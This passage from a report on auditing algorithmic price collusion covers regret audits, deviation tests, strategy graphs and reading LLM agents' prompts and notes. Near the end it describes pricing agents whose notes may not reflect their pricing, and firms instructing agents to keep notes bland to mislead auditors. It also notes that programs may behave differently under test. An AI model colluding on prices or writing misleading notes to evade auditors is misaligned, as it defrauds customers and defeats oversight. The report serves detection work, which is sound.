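for any *p* below 10. In the remaining 37% of requests it quotes exactly 10. If A quotes *p*, it wins with this probability and earns *p* − 6, which comes to 1.47 on average at every price in the range. A tiny change to B's rule makes a quote just under 10 A's best choice, and A's program learns it. B then wins the 63% of requests in which it quotes less, and it also earns 1.47 on average. The client pays 8.94 on average, although competition would bring the price down to 6. Together the sellers earn about 74% of what a monopolist would, which matches the lowest share in the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

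B has not made a mistake either, because quoting just below A would earn B almost 4 per request only until A's program learned to undercut B. B has committed itself to a pricing rule that makes a high price A's best reply, and this fits neither tacit collusion nor collusion by mistake.

In a regret audit, A passes and B fails with a regret of about 2.5 per request. Hartline and colleagues rely on this result in their reply. The sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level, so an audit of the whole market would catch one of them. Auditing only the seller that adopted the learning program would catch neither. Testing for external regret would be too weak even if the audit covered both sellers, because Hartline and colleagues construct an example in which both pass and still earn more than in any correlated equilibrium.

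In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. When customers always buy from one of the two sellers, programs that avoid external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. Domination-avoiding programs cannot, because they almost never use a price if another would have earned more in almost every round so far. If two sellers have always quoted 10, 9 would have earned more every time, so both programs stop using 10. At 9, they cut to 8 for the same reason, and they stop there because a cut to 7 would earn no more.

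Nisan and Zerah prove that two such programs end up within two price steps of the competitive price in the market they study. Programs that minimise calibrated regret are of this kind, as are several common methods, including Exp3. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues are not, because they also count future profits and can learn to avoid a price cut that raises profit now but leads to a price war.

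The guarantee would be hard to use on a bond platform. When the simulated dealers quoted a price of 5, clients declined about 70% of requests. In those rounds 5 and 4.9 both earn nothing, so it is not true that 4.9 earns more in almost every round, and realised profits would never show that 4.9 dominates 5. A dealer could therefore stay at 5 and still satisfy the definition.

The 2026 version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that, in markets where the lowest price wins every sale, a related class of programs ends at or next to the competitive price. In its experiments, high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used identical copies of Q-learning or of the bandit method UCB. An auditor could therefore start with an easy check of whether competing sellers run the same software with the same settings.

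Passing a regret audit shows that, at some plausible cost, the seller's prices over that period were close to the best replies to its rivals. A seller that passes may still have been willing to collude. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive one, the seller passes, which they accept because they judge outcomes and not intentions. Failing shows that the seller gave up short-run profit or logged too little data to show otherwise. It may have given up profit because of fear of a price war, a commitment like B's, poor learning or a badly built program. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in failing bad programs, since a seller that wants profit has no good reason to use one.

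### Testing the program itself

An auditor with a copy of the program can force a price cut and observe the response. Calvano and colleagues first did this with Q-learning sellers, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used it as one of three criteria in their electricity study. The test checks whether the price cut is punished, so high profit alone does not produce a positive result.

Koulouris and Campajola (*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, 2026) applied it to trading programs. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale pushes the price down for both, so competing agents rush to sell first, while cooperating agents would sell evenly. Neither agent sees the other's trades, but both see past prices. All ten trained pairs sold more slowly and at a lower cost than competing agents would have.

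Koulouris and Campajola then looked for a profitable deviation by training a new agent against a fixed copy of the pairs' average schedule. They forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation, then let it choose its own trades. From the second period to the fifth, its rival sold more than usual, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units to sell.

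To decide whether this deterred the deviation, they compared the gain with the punishment. The gain is what the deviating agent saves if its rival carries on as before, and the punishment is what the deviating agent loses because of the rival's actual response. In the running example, a seller that cuts from 10 to 9 gains 1 in that round. If its rival answers with 6 for one round and then returns to 10, the price cutter loses the 2 it would have earned, so the cut is unprofitable. For the trading agents, the punishment was larger than the gain in all 10,000 comparisons. The rival did about as well as if it had ignored the deviation, and it could have done better with a milder response.

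This is stronger evidence than a price that dips and recovers, but the 10,000 comparisons make it look stronger than it is. The asset's price had almost no random movement, so the 500 test episodes for each pair were nearly identical, and the independent evidence is closer to ten pairs tested in two directions. Koulouris and Campajola tested one first trade, not a multi-step plan like the one that made deviating profitable in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's work. A rival that passes up a better response may also have learned badly rather than learned to collude.

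*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that agents that saw only the current state stayed close to the competitive benchmark. Better-than-competitive results became much more frequent and lasting when the agents could use recent prices and their own past trades. An auditor can therefore use what a program remembers to decide whether a deviation test is worth running.

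In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose that the auditor query frozen copies of the programs in every possible situation. With five prices and a memory of one round, two sellers have 25 possible pairs of last quotes. The auditor draws an arrow from each pair to the pair of quotes that would follow. If both programs punish any departure from 10 with one round at 6, every other pair leads to (6, 6), which leads back to (10, 10). If they compete, every pair leads straight to the competitive price. The warning sign is a single pair through which nearly all paths return to the high price.

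Eschenbaum and Meylahn derived this measure from all 101 equilibria of a game with three prices, then tested it on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, where its correlation with the profit gain was 0.67. An auditor can use it without data on demand, costs or the competitive price. But no threshold separates collusion from competition, and the number of price combinations rises from 225 for two sellers with 15 prices each to about 760,000 for five sellers.

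The graph also misses two cases from the running example, because the method detects punishment followed by forgiveness, not high prices themselves. If both sellers go to 6 after a cut and stay there, nearly all paths end at 6 and the graph looks competitive. If both always quote 10 because neither learned anything else, every path leads straight to (10, 10), and the graph has the same shape as it would under competition.

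Reading a pricing agent's source code has limited use for detecting collusion. Hartline and colleagues note that an auditor can learn little from a neural network's code about how it behaves, and that tests cannot cover all the inputs a program will meet. They also cite the example of Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. An auditor that tests a copy of a seller's program has to make sure that the seller uses the same program in the market.

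### Prompts and notes

Language models leave text that an auditor can read, which Q-learning does not. This text includes the prompt, which may contain an instruction to keep prices high, and the notes that the model writes between rounds. An instruction to match a named rival would be useful evidence of what the firm intended.

A prompt that looks harmless is harder to judge. Neither of the prompts that Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 contained incriminating words, yet one led to clearly higher prices than the other. Changing a phrase, rerunning the agent and comparing the prices would be more informative than reading the prompt.

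An agent's notes can mislead an auditor in either direction. In tests by Fish and colleagues, changing the notes moved GPT-4's prices only slightly, so the notes do not fully explain the prices. A firm that knows an auditor will read the notes could also tell its agent to keep them bland, much as the firms that Kawai and Nakabayashi studied appear to have adjusted their bids.

| Tool | Access needed | Mechanism it can catch | Main source of error |
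|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and spread screens | Quotes, with estimates of cost and risk | Any cause of high or rigid prices, without telling them apart | Risk that justifies wide quotes |
| Missing price points | Quotes | A shared convention | Tick size and a taste for certain numbers |
| Break when sellers adopt software | Quotes and adoption dates | Any effect of the software | Other changes at the same time |
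| Bidding screens | All bids, including losing ones | Arrangements about who wins | Costs that depend on past wins; firms that learn to pass |
| Regret audit | One seller's logs, or every seller's to judge the market | Tacit collusion, collusion by mistake and commitment to high prices | Unknown costs and too little exploration |
| Strategy graph | Answers from frozen copies of all the programs | Punishment followed by a return to high prices | Permanent punishment looks like competition |
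| Deviation test | Working copies of the programs | Learned punishment | Deviations that nobody tested |
| Prompts and notes | The language model's instructions and records | Stated plans to keep prices high | Text that does not determine the price |
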